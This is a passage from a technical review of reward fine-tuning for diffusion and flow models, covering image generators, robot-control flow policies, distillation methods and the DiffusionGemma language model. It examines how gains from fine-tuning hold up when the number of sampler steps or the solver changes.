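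They also connect their method to DDPO by proving that, at η = 1 and with no discretization error, maximizing the probability of a denoising step has the same optimum as ordinary score matching. DDPO in effect uses the next, slightly less noisy image as its target, while their method uses the clean image.

The clean image is a more precise target than DDPO's. For standard normal data, their formula gives DDPO's target 2.6 times the variance of the clean-image target for a step from t = 0.5 to 0.4, and 10 times for a step a quarter as long. Removing the step probabilities can therefore speed up training without changing what an ideal network learns.

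The proof assumes that neighboring noisy images have the same joint distribution whether the model generates them or the noising process produces them. This holds if the network is the true score of its own outputs. Because the proof assumes this match, it cannot show that training keeps the network equal to that score. The proof also does not cover Flow-GRPO's usual noise level of η ≈ 0.5.

On SD3.5-M, advantage-weighted matching reached Flow-GRPO's GenEval score of 0.95 about 16.5 times faster in GPU time and finished at 0.985. The method generated images in 14 steps but computed the loss at six noise levels per image. In a separate test, generating the training images with or without noise led to similar rewards for text rendering and ImageReward. Xue, Ge and colleagues state that any ODE or SDE sampler can run the fine-tuned model, but they do not test this.

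### Comparing losses, likelihoods and samplers

Because these methods differ in several ways at once, Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, compared the choices separately on SD3.5-M. They estimated the likelihood of an image either by adding up the log-probabilities of the sampler's steps or from the finished image alone:

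log p_θ(x₀) ≈ constant − E[w(t) |v_θ(xₜ, t) − v|²]

The second estimate comes from the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a standard lower bound on the log-likelihood. It works with images from any sampler, including ODE samplers.

They combined this estimate with several losses. Exact policy gradient (EPG) raises the likelihood of images with above-average rewards. Proximal exact policy gradient (PEPG) adds a penalty for changing the model too much in one update. Proximal advantage regression (PAR) fits the change in log-likelihood to the advantage. The table gives the ELBO results after 360 epochs of training on GenEval.

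| Loss | Training images | Updates per epoch | GenEval | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPG | 40 noisy steps | 1 | 0.90 | 22.00 |
| EPG | 10 ODE steps | 2 | 0.96 | 22.77 |
| PEPG | 40 noisy steps | 2 | 0.96 | 23.25 |
| PEPG | 10 ODE steps | 2 | 0.96 | 22.85 |
| PAR | 40 noisy steps | 1 | 0.94 | 22.79 |
| PAR | 10 ODE steps | 2 | 0.96 | 22.97 |

The evidence that training on images from an ODE sampler produces a better final model is weak. EPG scored 0.06 lower when its training images came from a noisy sampler, but that run had half as many updates as the ODE run and was the only one that needed gradient clipping to remain stable. PEPG had the same number of updates with both samplers, and its GenEval scores were equal. Its PickScore was 0.40 higher with noisy training images, but three repeated ODE runs had a standard deviation of 0.35.

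These methods make training faster. Using the ELBO on images sampled with noise, training reached a GenEval score of 0.95 about 1.24 times as fast as Flow-GRPO, even though it took 40 steps per image and Flow-GRPO took 10. With images sampled by an ODE, it was 4.68 times as fast. The two ELBO versions needed similar numbers of prompts, so most of the difference in speed between them comes from the time taken to generate images.

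Choi and colleagues prove that EPG, PEPG and PAR all have the tilted distribution as their optimum, but the proof assumes exact likelihoods. In their experiments, the weight from the derivation of the bound, w(t) = (1 − t)/t, performed worse than a constant weight or one that adapts to the size of the error. The versions that work best are therefore further from the exact likelihoods that the proof assumes.

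### Evidence from changes of sampler

Choi and colleagues evaluated every model with a deterministic sampler, so the PEPG model trained on noisy images achieved its high GenEval score without that noise. Their GenEval tests also used classifier-free guidance at a scale of 4.5, although the ELBO models had trained without it. The original model scores 0.63 with guidance and 0.24 without, so a final score of 0.96 with guidance is a gain of 0.33. The improvement from 0.24 to 0.95 in their abstract also includes the effect of turning guidance on.

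DiffusionNFT provides the clearest example of a change in both step count and solver. Its single-reward runs used a second-order ODE solver with 10 steps to generate training images and a first-order solver with 40 steps to generate test images. The tuned scores below were all obtained without guidance.

| Reward | SD3.5-M, no guidance | SD3.5-M, guidance | Flow-GRPO | DiffusionNFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
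| GenEval | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Text rendering | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| PickScore | 20.51 | 22.34 | 23.62 | 24.03 |

The training loss used only the ten noise levels that the sampler visited. Most of the 40 evaluation steps therefore used the network at noise levels it was not directly trained on, but the scores were still high. This suggests that the network interpolates well between noise levels.

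Flow-GRPO, however, uses step probabilities and scores almost as high, so high scores after a change from 10 steps to 40 are not evidence that removing those probabilities improves transfer. Zheng and colleagues also give no scores for the original and tuned models under the 10-step training sampler, so we don't know how much of the gain is retained.

None of the three reinforcement-learning papers runs the same finished model with several step counts or solvers. They compare samplers for generating training images, then evaluate with a fixed procedure. Only Xue, Ge and colleagues claim that the finished model works with any sampler, but they report no measurements of this. Zheng and colleagues and Choi and colleagues claim a free choice of solver only for generating the training images.

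## Robot-control policies run at fewer solver steps than in training

Robotics researchers have tested the same finished model at several step counts, which DiffusionNFT and similar image papers did not do. They run these tests because a robot has to choose each action within milliseconds, and every solver step adds delay. Their reward is the task's own return, such as points for running fast or lifting an object, and involves no learned reward model that could misjudge the output. A drop at a new step count therefore means worse behavior on the task.

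### Turning noise into a motor action

A policy maps what a robot observes, such as its joint angles or a camera image, to its next action, usually a short list of joint commands. Many reinforcement-learning policies are Gaussian, meaning the network outputs a mean and a variance for each command. If a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, a Gaussian policy tends to average the two routes (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026, *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*).

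A flow policy can represent both routes. It turns Gaussian noise z into an action a, much as an image model turns noise into an image, but its network v(x, t | s) also receives the observation s. With t again as the noise level, K Euler steps repeat the update

x ← x − v(x, t | s)/K

at t = 1, 1 − 1/K, …, 1/K. A humanoid controller that acts 50 times a second has 20 milliseconds for each action. For one such controller, *FlowStride* (2026) compares a diffusion policy that makes 60 network calls per action with a flow policy that makes four. The diffusion policy needs 206 million arithmetic operations per action, and the flow policy needs 14 million.

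*ARCFLOW* (Tran and Yu, 2026) defines J_K, the return at solver budget K, as the expected total reward of an episode in which the policy generates every action with K solver steps. The policy's weights are the same for every K. A small error in each action can cause a large drop in J_K, because a poor action changes the situation the robot faces next.

### Three ways to train a flow policy on rewards

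PPO's probability ratio is expensive to compute for a flow policy. McAllister, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Flow Matching Policy Gradients*, replace it in their method, flow policy optimization (FPO), with

exp(L_old(a) − L_new(a))

where L(a) is the flow-matching loss on the action after mixing it with fresh noise. The ratio exceeds 1 when the new network fits the action better than the old one did. The sampler does not appear in it, and McAllister and colleagues state that FPO allows any number of steps in both training and use.

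Diffusion policy policy optimization (DPPO) instead treats every denoising step as an action, as DDPO does for images. ReinFlow, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) developed, applies the same idea to flow policies. It adds noise to each Euler step, and a second network learns how much:

x′ = x − v(x, t | s)/K + σ w

where w is standard Gaussian noise. Each step then has an exact probability, however long it is, so ReinFlow can train at four steps or even one. But the formula has no score term to balance the added noise. Even a perfect network would therefore produce different actions with and without it.

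### Training at four steps and acting in one

Tran and Yu compared these methods on 30 simulated tasks: 21 from DM Control (a standard set of control problems), three involving a robot arm, and six involving walking or other whole-body movement. ArcFlow is their own method, FPO++ is a later version of FPO, and PolicyFlow estimates probability ratios from changes in the velocity. Every policy started from random weights and trained on about 63 million interactions. The baselines always collected experience with four solver steps. The table gives returns at 1, 4 and 16 steps for five of the tasks.

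| Method | CheetahRun | WalkerRun | ReacherEasy | PandaPickCube | Op3Joystick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO | 409, 894, 895 | 416, 620, 614 | 921, 968, 968 | 700, 750, 748 | 7.5, 10.8, 11.0 |
| FPO++ | 156, 827, 813 | 292, 484, 475 | 927, 966, 963 | 332, 392, 402 | 6.7, 11.1, 10.6 |
| DPPO | 469, 457, 437 | 81, 79, 77 | 931, 930, 923 | 267, 265, 258 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |
| ReinFlow | 410, 728, 706 | 130, 312, 308 | 866, 964, 964 | 119, 130, 132 | 1.6, 11.8, 11.8 |
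| PolicyFlow | 672, 677, 677 | 290, 289, 289 | 929, 935, 934 | 138, 151, 158 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 |
| ArcFlow | 849, 868, 859 | 537, 567, 563 | 968, 970, 969 | 719, 769, 754 | 10.5, 11.9, 11.9 |

Adding solver steps usually changed returns little, although ReinFlow's return on the FingerSpin task fell from 407 at four steps to 317 at 16. Cutting to one step did much more harm. On CheetahRun, FPO lost more than half of its four-step return and FPO++ lost about four-fifths.

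Tran and Yu count a policy as collapsed on a task if its return with one solver step is less than half its return with 16. They report collapse on two tasks for FPO, four for FPO++ and three for ReinFlow, but the mean returns they print give four, five and five. They note that the count depends on the choice of training runs and the method of combining them. By either count, each method avoids collapse on at least 25 of the 30 tasks.

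DPPO and PolicyFlow do not collapse when run with fewer steps, but DPPO scores about 80 on WalkerRun at every step count, while FPO scores 416 even with one step. A policy that has learned little can still have a high ratio of one-step to 16-step return, so the ratio is useful only alongside the returns.

ArcFlow also has no collapses and has the highest one-step return on 25 of the 30 tasks. Most of its lead over FPO, the strongest baseline on many tasks, appears only at one step. Averaged over the 21 DM Control tasks, ArcFlow scores 600 at four steps and 577 at one, while FPO scores 572 and 439.

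This benchmark is the developers' own, and its baselines are adapted versions of published methods. DPPO normally fine-tunes a pretrained diffusion policy, but here it trained a flow policy from random weights. ReinFlow also normally starts from a pretrained policy. The FPO++ baseline omits one of the two changes that define FPO++, a stricter limit on updates that make actions less likely. The FPO++ developers found that this limit helped when training walking robots. In the robot-arm comparisons, training settings also differ between methods. The benchmark is therefore weaker evidence about which published method is best than about how each trained policy responds to fewer steps.

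### A loss that ignores the first step

Tran and Yu trace part of FPO's problem to its loss. Take an action a, mix it with noise ε to get x = (1 − t)a + tε, and let u = ε − a be the correct velocity. FPO first converts the network's velocity into a noise estimate:

ε̂ = x + (1 − t)v

If v = u, this gives exactly ε. For any other v, the error is

ε̂ − ε = (1 − t)(v − u)

so the squared error in the noise is (1 − t)² times the squared error in the velocity. The weight is 9/16 at t = 0.25, 1/16 at t = 0.75, and zero at t = 1. A one-step solver calls the network only at t = 1 and returns a = z − v(z, 1 | s), so the loss puts no weight on the only velocity it uses.

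A network could therefore have a very low loss and still produce a bad action in one step. Tran and Yu give the example of a velocity error that is zero until t = 1 − δ and then rises linearly to c at t = 1. The one-step action is off by c, but the loss is only c²δ³/30, or c²/30,000 for δ = 0.1.

A four-step solver also starts at t = 1, but unlike a one-step solver, it can correct a bad first step. Suppose only one action a is good in some situation, so the correct velocity is (x − a)/t. Even if the first step goes in a completely wrong direction, the last step starts at t = 1/4 and moves x by −(1/4)(x − a)/(1/4) = −(x − a), which lands exactly on a.

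A simple remedy is to use a velocity loss, which measures the error in the velocity directly. Tran and Yu tested this on 25 tasks, averaging scores after scaling them within each task. The velocity loss raised FPO's one-step score from 0.350 to 0.534, but it reduced the area under the four-step learning curve, a measure of how quickly and how well the policy learned, from 0.587 to 0.333. McAllister and colleagues had seen a similar drop on ten tasks with ten solver steps, where the average reward was 759 with the noise loss and 665 with the velocity loss. They suggest that the noise loss works better because its scale does not depend on the scale of the actions.

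Other results suggest that the weighting is only part of the cause. *ReFPO* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained FPO on ten simulated tasks with ten solver steps, then tested it with ten steps and with one.

| Training method | Reward, 10 steps | Reward, 1 step |
|---|---|---|
| FPO, noise prediction | 641 | 565 |
| FPO, velocity prediction | 602 | 533 |
| ReinFlow | 416 | 339 |
| Flow-GRPO | 475 | 0.0001 |
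| ReFPO | 686 | 690 |

The noise version of FPO outperformed the velocity version even with one step, and both kept about 88% of their ten-step reward. If the vanishing weight were the main problem, the velocity version should have kept a larger share. In a second experiment by Wang and colleagues, a simulated humanoid imitated recorded human movements, and ordinary FPO performed no worse with fewer steps. When the policy received targets for every joint, it succeeded 96.2% of the time with ten steps and 96.9% with one.

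ReinFlow's losses also need another explanation, because its step probabilities depend on the velocity at t = 1. But ReinFlow optimizes that velocity for the first of several short steps, and the network can correct the course in later steps. Its training doesn't require a single full-length step in the same direction to reach a good action.

Flow-GRPO's near-total loss may come partly from a weight that also falls to zero. In the schedule that Liu and colleagues used for images, the noise grows without limit as t approaches 1. Under this schedule, the velocity's effect on the step's log-probability is proportional to (1 − t)/t, which reaches zero at t = 1 unless the implementation caps the noise.

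ReFPO adds the flow-matching loss on every collected action, good or bad, to the FPO objective, scaled by a small coefficient. Wang and colleagues added this term to straighten the solver's paths, because a single Euler step is exact when the velocity is constant along the path. ReFPO's one-step reward matched its ten-step reward, but this result depends on the coefficient. At half the chosen value, the one-step reward was 556, slightly below ordinary FPO's.

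### How ArcFlow trains for several budgets

ArcFlow combines velocity supervision with three other changes. It measures the velocity error at four fixed noise levels, t = 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, with equal weight, and averages the errors before applying PPO's clipping. At t = 1, the error equals the squared distance between the collected action and the action that a single step from fresh noise would produce. A quarter of the training signal therefore concerns one-step actions, even when the policy collects its experience with 16 steps.

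ArcFlow also cycles through eight step counts from 1 to 16 while collecting experience. After each cycle, it tests the policy at 1, 4 and 16 steps and records the lowest of the three returns. It keeps the checkpoint whose lowest return is highest. These tests increase the number of interactions by 2.75%. Tran and Yu use separate episodes to choose the checkpoint and to report its score.

The next table adds the changes one at a time. The worst-budget score summarizes performance at whichever tested step count gives the lowest return.

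| Version | One-step score | Worst-budget score | Four-step learning curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPO | 0.350 | 0.334 | 0.587 |
| Velocity loss | 0.534 | 0.508 | 0.333 |
| Fixed noise levels, training at 4 steps | 0.612 | 0.593 | 0.700 |
| Cycling through 1, 4 and 16 steps | 0.646 | 0.635 | 0.612 |
| Cycling through all eight budgets | 0.668 | 0.623 | 0.661 |
| Choosing the checkpoint by its worst budget | 0.711 | 0.685 | 0.667 |

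The velocity loss accounts for about half of the total improvement at one step. It worsens learning at four steps, but the fixed noise levels more than make up for this. With both changes, a policy trained only at four steps reaches 0.612 at one step, so most of the improvement does not require training at several step counts.

Cycling through all eight budgets instead of three slightly lowered the worst-budget score. Choosing the checkpoint by its worst-budget score then raised that score by 0.062. The scores have no error bars, so the smaller differences may not be reliable. On a few tasks, including CartpoleBalance and PandaOpenCabinet, the selected checkpoint scored higher than the learning curve leading up to it, so part of ArcFlow's result on those tasks comes from choosing a good checkpoint.

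### Losing an ability that the policy already had

The 30-task benchmark can't show that reinforcement learning erases one-step ability, because its policies started from random weights. A low one-step return may only mean that the policy never learned to act in one step. To show a loss, researchers need to know how well the policy acted in one step before reinforcement learning.

Tran and Yu compare one and four solver steps, before and after fine-tuning, on one task in which a robot arm has to handle a can using camera images. The starting policy, trained on demonstrations, is a shortcut model, which takes the length of each solver step as an input and learns to make one long step agree with two shorter ones. It succeeded 56.2% of the time with one step and 59.7% with four. After standard ReinFlow training at four steps, it succeeded 92.5% of the time with four steps but only 1.5% with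 one.

Training raised the policy's score by 32.8 percentage points at four steps but lowered it by 54.7 points at one step, for a retained gain of −1.67. Unlike most of the image experiments, this one has scores for both the original and the tuned policy at both step counts.

The step-length input is a more likely explanation than the (1 − t)² weighting, which cannot be the cause because ReinFlow does not use the noise loss. Training at four steps only gives the network a step length of 1/4, so the objective does not constrain the network's output at a step length of 1, which one-step generation uses. Changes to the shared weights can therefore ruin that output.

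Tran and Yu also trained a one-step specialist, a policy that cycled through 1, 2 and 4 steps, and a version of ArcFlow. The ArcFlow version keeps ReinFlow's objective but also compares the actions generated at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps against those the policy took in training, giving more weight to the successful ones. It then looks for an update that helps the step count that would otherwise benefit least. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five training runs.

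| Steps | Before training | One-step specialist | Cycling | ArcFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.2 | 98.0 | 85.3 | 91.1 |
| 2 | 56.2 | 83.3 | 96.7 | 95.3 |
| 4 | 59.7 | 78.3 | 98.2 | 93.5 |
| 8 | 65.0 | 74.6 | 78.3 | 96.3 |
| 16 | 70.6 | 83.9 | 88.9 | 97.1 |

Running a policy at more steps than in training does less damage than running it at fewer. Training at one step also improved the policy at every other step count, although the gain at 16 steps was only about a third of the gain at one step. If a robot will always use one step, training at one step is simpler than ArcFlow and works better. ArcFlow is more useful when the same policy has to run on hardware of different speeds.

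Cycling did best at 2 and 4 steps but much worse at 8, a step count it had not used in training. ArcFlow trained on all five step counts in the table, so its results do not show how it would perform at others. The experiment covers only one task and one pretrained policy, so it shows that reinforcement learning can erase a policy's ability to work in one step, but not how often this happens.

### From 50 steps in simulation to 5 on a robot

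Policies have also worked on real robots after a large but less extreme cut in solver steps. Yi, Choi and colleagues (2026) introduced FPO++ in *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* and used it to train a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation with 50 solver steps. They then ran the policy on the physical robot with 5 steps, and the robot followed recorded dances, runs and jumps lasting about two and a half minutes on average. For walking tasks, they trained with 64 steps because 8 or 16 made training less stable and the network is small enough that extra steps add little computation. Flow-GRPO instead trains with fewer steps than it uses at inference.

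Yi and colleagues also changed the starting noise. In training, the policy started each action from random noise so that it would explore, but on the robot it always started from zero, which removed the randomness from the action. One pretrained policy for the can task succeeded 71% of the time when started from zero but only 10% when started from random noise. The robot's success therefore shows that the policy survived both changes together, and starting from zero may have offset some of the harm from using fewer steps.

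### What carries over to images

The one-step results carry over least to image models. At t = 1 the network's action input is pure noise, which contains no information about the action in the training example. The best velocity under ordinary flow matching is therefore the noise z minus the average action for that observation, and one step returns this average whatever the starting noise. In many control tasks the average of several good actions is also a good action, whereas averaging several good images produces a blur. A velocity loss at t = 1 can therefore help a robot act in one step, but it cannot make an ordinary image model produce sharp images in one step.

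Unlike robot developers, image developers usually train with few steps and generate with many. Going from 4 steps to 16 was mostly harmless for robot policies, but the DDPO image model that Zhao and colleagues trained at 50 steps lost most of its small gain at 100. A motor action is at most a few dozen numbers, so extra steps may have less to change than in an image.

These methods have had little direct testing on images. McAllister and colleagues tried FPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found it unstable. Image quality broke down even when they removed the reward and gave every image the same weight. They attribute this to repeatedly training on images generated with classifier-free guidance. DiffusionNFT later trained without guidance and avoided the problem.

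Cycling through budgets would also take more compute for images. ArcFlow's eight budgets average 6.5 steps, compared with 4 for the baselines, so generating the training images would take about 60% longer if network calls take nearly all of the time.

Choosing a checkpoint by its reward at its worst step count is easier to adopt, since it only requires scoring test images at several step counts. But an image model usually scores lowest at the smallest step count, both before and after fine-tuning, so this rule would in effect select for that step count alone. Subtracting the original model's score at each step count, then choosing the checkpoint with the largest minimum gain, would avoid this.

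## Sampler changes after release: distilled models, speed-up add-ons and user settings

The robot policies kept the same weights when the step count changed. After a developer releases a model, other people may also change the weights, by training a faster model to imitate it or merging it with a speed-up add-on. Either change can erase the gain from fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuned network works with every sampler. Users who keep the released weights can also erase the gain through their choice of settings, such as the guidance weight.

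### How a student copies a teacher

Distillation trains a student network to do in a few steps what a teacher network does in many. *DiffusionOPD* (2026) divides the methods into two families. Trajectory distillation trains the student to imitate the teacher's path from noise to image, while distribution matching compares the images the two models produce.

Consistency distillation is a trajectory method. Every point on an ODE path leads to the same finished image, so the student learns to jump from any point straight to the end. Each round of training has four steps:

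1. Take an image from a dataset and add noise.
2. Run the teacher's ODE solver for one step, to a slightly lower noise level.
3. Have the student predict the finished image from both points.
4. Adjust the student so that its prediction from the noisier point matches the other prediction.

The student is designed to return its input when there is almost no noise, and training spreads correct predictions from there to higher noise levels. *Reward Guided Latent Consistency Distillation* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used this method with Stable Diffusion v2.1 as the teacher and noiseless DDIM as the solver. The teacher used classifier-free guidance with a weight between 5 and 15, which the student received as an input. The student therefore learns how the teacher behaves with guidance and without sampling noise.

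Distribution matching distillation (DMD) does not follow the teacher's path. The student generates an image, and the method adds noise to it. The teacher then supplies the score of its own distribution at that noisy image, and a second network, which trains continuously on the student's images, supplies the score of the student's distribution. Each update moves the student's image in the direction

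s_teacher − s_student

The difference is zero at every noise level once the two distributions match.

The two methods can copy different things from the same reward-tuned teacher. In the exactly solvable model, a teacher trained at stochasticity scale η has a score shift δ(s) at noise time s. A consistency student copies the teacher's ODE output, which has mean 2a/(1 + η²). A distribution-matching student with mean output μ has a score shift of μe^(−s). If all noise times count equally, its updates stop when

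∫ e^(−s) (δ(s) − μe^(−s)) ds = 0, so μ = 2 ∫ e^(−s) δ(s) ds

This is exactly the mean the teacher would produce with standard noise, η′ = 1. For a teacher trained at η = 0.5, about Flow-GRPO's noise level, the consistency student's mean is 1.60a and the distribution-matching student's is 0.64a, compared with a target of a. Both students reach the target only if the teacher trained at η = 1. Real distillation weights the noise levels differently and real networks share weights across them, so these figures illustrate the problem but do not predict its size.

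A student can also lose behavior that its teacher has under every sampler. DMD minimizes KL(student ‖ teacher), which penalizes images the teacher would rarely make but only weakly penalizes leaving out some of the teacher's images. *Distribution Matching Distillation Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that plain DMD reduced diversity on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (SD3-M) from 0.684 to 0.566, as measured by LPIPS, which scores how different images look.

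Some distillation methods add a second training target that could overwrite the reward tuning. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Flash-DMD* that distribution matching alone produced images with too much contrast and too little texture. They therefore use it only at high noise levels and train the low noise levels against real images with a discriminator. Real images do not reflect the teacher's reward tuning, so this could move fine details back towards how they looked before that tuning.

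### Reward tuning before, after or during distillation

Jiang and colleagues compared training orders on SD3-M. For reward tuning, they used ReFL, which follows the gradient of a reward model. The table lists HPSv2.1 scores multiplied by 100 and scores on DPG-Bench, which tests how well images match long, detailed prompts.

| Training order | HPSv2.1 | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Reward tuning of the many-step model | 31.06 | 86.43 |
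| The same, followed by distillation | 30.42 | 85.92 |
| Reward tuning and distillation together | 31.42 | 86.08 |

Distillation lowered the tuned model's HPSv2.1 score by 0.64, but it also lowers the score of an untuned model. In the paper's main experiments, the original SD3-M scored 28.40, a DMD student scored 28.02, and a student of DMD2, a later version of the method, scored 27.37. If those baselines also applied here, tuning would have raised the teacher's score by 2.66 and the student's by 2.40 or 3.05, which is 0.90 or 1.15 times the teacher's gain. This estimate is rough because the two sets of experiments used different training settings. It suggests that most of the gain survived distillation and that the 0.64 drop may be largely the usual effect of using fewer steps.

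Tuning the student after distillation gave worse results than joint training. The training reward rose higher, but the reward on test prompts stopped improving and the DPG-Bench score collapsed. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty's reference model, a student that has already lost some of the teacher's variety.

Their joint method, DMDR, keeps the original teacher as the reference. After an initial stage, it minimizes

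L_DMD + λ L_reward

The first term pulls the student towards the teacher's distribution, much as the KL penalty does in ordinary reward fine-tuning. A larger λ weakens that pull. Raising λ from 0.5 to 2 increased the HPSv2.1 score from 32.11 to 32.77 but reduced the DPG-Bench score from 85.30 to 82.48, below the original model's 84.08.

In the initial stage, the student's images are too poor for a reward model to judge reliably, so DMDR only multiplies each distillation update by a weight that grows with the image's reward. Jiang and colleagues describe this as distilling towards a "reward-tilted" teacher. However, the update is zero wherever the teacher's and student's scores agree, whatever the weight, so a student that could match the teacher exactly would still end up with the untilted distribution. The weights only affect which errors an imperfect student corrects first. This fits the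 experiment, where the weighting sped up early progress but the reward then leveled off until the method added L_reward.

The next table compares DMDR with other methods on SD3-M and SDXL.

| Model and method | Steps | HPSv2.1 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, original | 50 | 27.15 | 22.11 |
| SDXL, ReFL only | 50 | 33.19 | 22.81 |
| SDXL, DMD2 only | 4 | 28.57 | 22.15 |
| SDXL, DMD2 then PSO | 4 | 29.87 | 22.26 |
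| SDXL, DMDR | 4 | 32.98 | 22.71 |
| SD3-M, original | 50 | 28.40 | 22.18 |
| SD3-M, ReFL only | 50 | 32.07 | 22.01 |
| SD3-M, DMD2 only | 4 | 27.37 | 21.77 |
| SD3-M, Hyper-SD | 8 | 22.45 | 20.28 |
| SD3-M, DMDR | 4 | 32.11 | 22.49 |

Pairwise sample optimization (PSO) tunes an already distilled model on pairs of images. On SDXL, it raised the HPSv2.1 score by 1.31, while joint training scored 4.42 above the plain distilled model. Hyper-SD also applies reward tuning after distillation, and it scores far below the original SD3-M. We can't tell how much of the gap comes from distillation and how much from reward tuning, because the table has no Hyper-SD model without reward tuning.

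DMDR used HPSv2.1 as one of its training rewards, which gives it an advantage on that metric. It did not train on PickScore, but it still beat the original models and the other few-step models on it. DMDR did not recover diversity, as measured by LPIPS. On SD3-M it scored 0.555, close to 0.566 for plain DMD and 0.560 for ReFL at 50 steps.

*Guiding Distribution Matching Distillation with Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that simply adding the distillation and reward losses ignores conflicts between them. The distillation gradient points towards the teacher's distribution regardless of human preferences, so the reward gradient can point elsewhere and lead the student to exploit the reward model. A reward based on the teacher does not remove this risk. *ReDiF* (2025) uses reinforcement learning for the distillation itself and rewards a Stable Diffusion v1.5 student for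 images that resemble the teacher's. When the researchers continued training past the planned 20 epochs to 50, quality soon declined, and by epoch 35 the images had artifacts that the reward did not penalize.

### A reward on one-step predictions

Li and colleagues had earlier combined distillation and reward tuning. They added a reward to the consistency loss and applied it to the image that the student predicts in a single step. They then generated images in two and four steps, so their results include a change of step count. The HPSv2.1 figures below are averages over the benchmark's four image styles. Lower FID is better.

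| Model | Steps | HPSv2.1 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v2.1 (teacher) | 50 | 25.1 | 12.7 |
| Student without reward | 4 | 20.2 | 19.1 |
| Student, HPSv2.1 reward | 2 | 32.9 | 24.0 |
| Student, HPSv2.1 reward | 4 | 34.0 | 25.1 |
| Student, ImageReward | 2 | 31.0 | 32.1 |
| Student, ImageReward | 4 | 31.7 | 42.7 |

Applying a reward to one-step predictions produced large gains at four steps. We can't compare these with the gain at two steps because there is no two-step score for the plain student.

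The ImageReward student's HPSv2.1 rose with more steps, but its FID became much worse. Its images contained fine-grained noise, and each extra step may have added more. Li and colleagues suspect that HPSv2.1 did not penalize the noise because it shrinks images before scoring them. They reduced the problem by training a small reward model on the compressed image representation and optimizing the student against that model instead. FID at four steps then improved from 42.7 to 17.2, but HPSv2.1 fell from 31.7 to 26.9.

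Human preferences also did not match the reward scores. At four steps, raters preferred the student trained on HPSv2.1 to the 50-step teacher 57.1% of the time. They preferred a student trained on CLIPScore to the teacher 59.4% of the time, although its HPSv2.1 score was only 27.5. After distillation, a high reward at a new step count is therefore weak evidence of better images unless human ratings or an unrelated metric also improve.

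### DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma, an open-weight language model, also combines reward tuning with distillation. According to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), the developers made it from Gemma 4, which writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. DiffusionGemma instead fills a block of 256 tokens with random tokens, then revises the whole block repeatedly.

At each step, the network predicts a probability distribution for every position. The sampler draws a token for each position and ranks the positions from lowest entropy (most certain) to highest. It keeps tokens from the top of this ranking until their total entropy passes 0.1, then replaces all the others with new random tokens. For example, it would keep 11 tokens if every position had an entropy of 0.01, and 101 if every position had an entropy of 0.001. A network with lower-entropy predictions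 therefore finishes in fewer steps.

The sampler stops early when the average entropy falls to 0.005 or less and the most likely tokens have not changed since the previous step. Otherwise it stops after 48 steps. The step count therefore depends partly on training, so fine-tuning can change it even if the user changes no settings.

Using few steps causes errors because the sampler chooses all the tokens in a step independently. Two tokens may each fit the previous version of the block but not each other. With more steps, the network has more chances to correct such mismatches.

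After the first training stage, which was supervised, the model kept improving as the maximum number of steps rose to 192, but it did badly at 48. It would begin a sensible chain of reasoning and then repeat the same tokens. The repetition made the network very confident, which triggered the early stop, so the failed runs looked efficient. A low step count is therefore a useful measure of speed only if the answers are also good.

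Changing the maximum number of steps also changes the temperature, which controls how random the token choices are. The temperature falls from 0.8 to 0.4 over the full 48 or 192 steps, so after 40 steps it is about 0.47 with a maximum of 48 but about 0.72 with a maximum of 192.

The second stage combined reinforcement learning with sampler distillation. The model acted as its own teacher, generating text with a high maximum number of steps and a milder fall in temperature. Training then raised the reward and taught the model to reach similar results in fewer steps. As the model became more confident, the teacher runs stopped earlier, so it learned from progressively shorter examples.

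This stage raised the average score on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) and LiveCodeBench-v6 (programming problems) by 10 points. It also increased output from 5 tokens per network pass to nearly 20. The final model averages about 12 steps per 256-token block, plus one pass to store the finished block, which works out to about 19.7 tokens per pass. At 5 tokens per pass, a block takes about 50 steps, so the supervised model's figure probably comes from runs that allowed more than 48 steps per block.

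Google DeepMind also tested different step counts with the early stop turned off and the temperature fixed at 1. The final model improved steadily up to 48 steps and only slightly after that, while the supervised model improved up to 192. The gain from the second stage should therefore shrink between 48 and 192 steps. The reward and distillation objectives changed the same weights in the same updates, so these results don't show how much each contributed to the gain.

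The final weights can also generate text in the ordinary way, one token at a time. This is a far bigger change of sampler than any in the image experiments, and it improved the scores.

| Test | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma, one token at a time | DiffusionGemma, whole blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| LiveCodeBench-v6 | 77.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |

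Generating tokens in blocks is about seven times as fast, at 1,479 tokens per second compared with 204. The model scores 19 points below Gemma 4 on the mathematics test, mostly because of the block sampler. The same weights score 15 points higher without it.

Later fine-tuning can change the speed again. On Sudoku, the released model used 41 steps per block and solved no puzzles. After supervised fine-tuning on puzzles, it used 11 steps per block and solved 84%.

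### Merging an accelerator with a tuned model

Users of image models can get few-step generation without distilling anything themselves. An accelerator adapter is a small file of weight changes that someone else produced by distilling the original model, for example with the latent consistency (LCM) or Lightning method. A user can add these changes to a reward-tuned version of the same model:

W = W_original + Δ_reward + Δ_speed

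Each weight change was trained without the other. A network's output is not linear in its weights, so the merged model's output generally differs from the original output plus the effects of the two changes applied separately. The difference should be small if both changes are small, but an accelerator has to change the network's behavior substantially.

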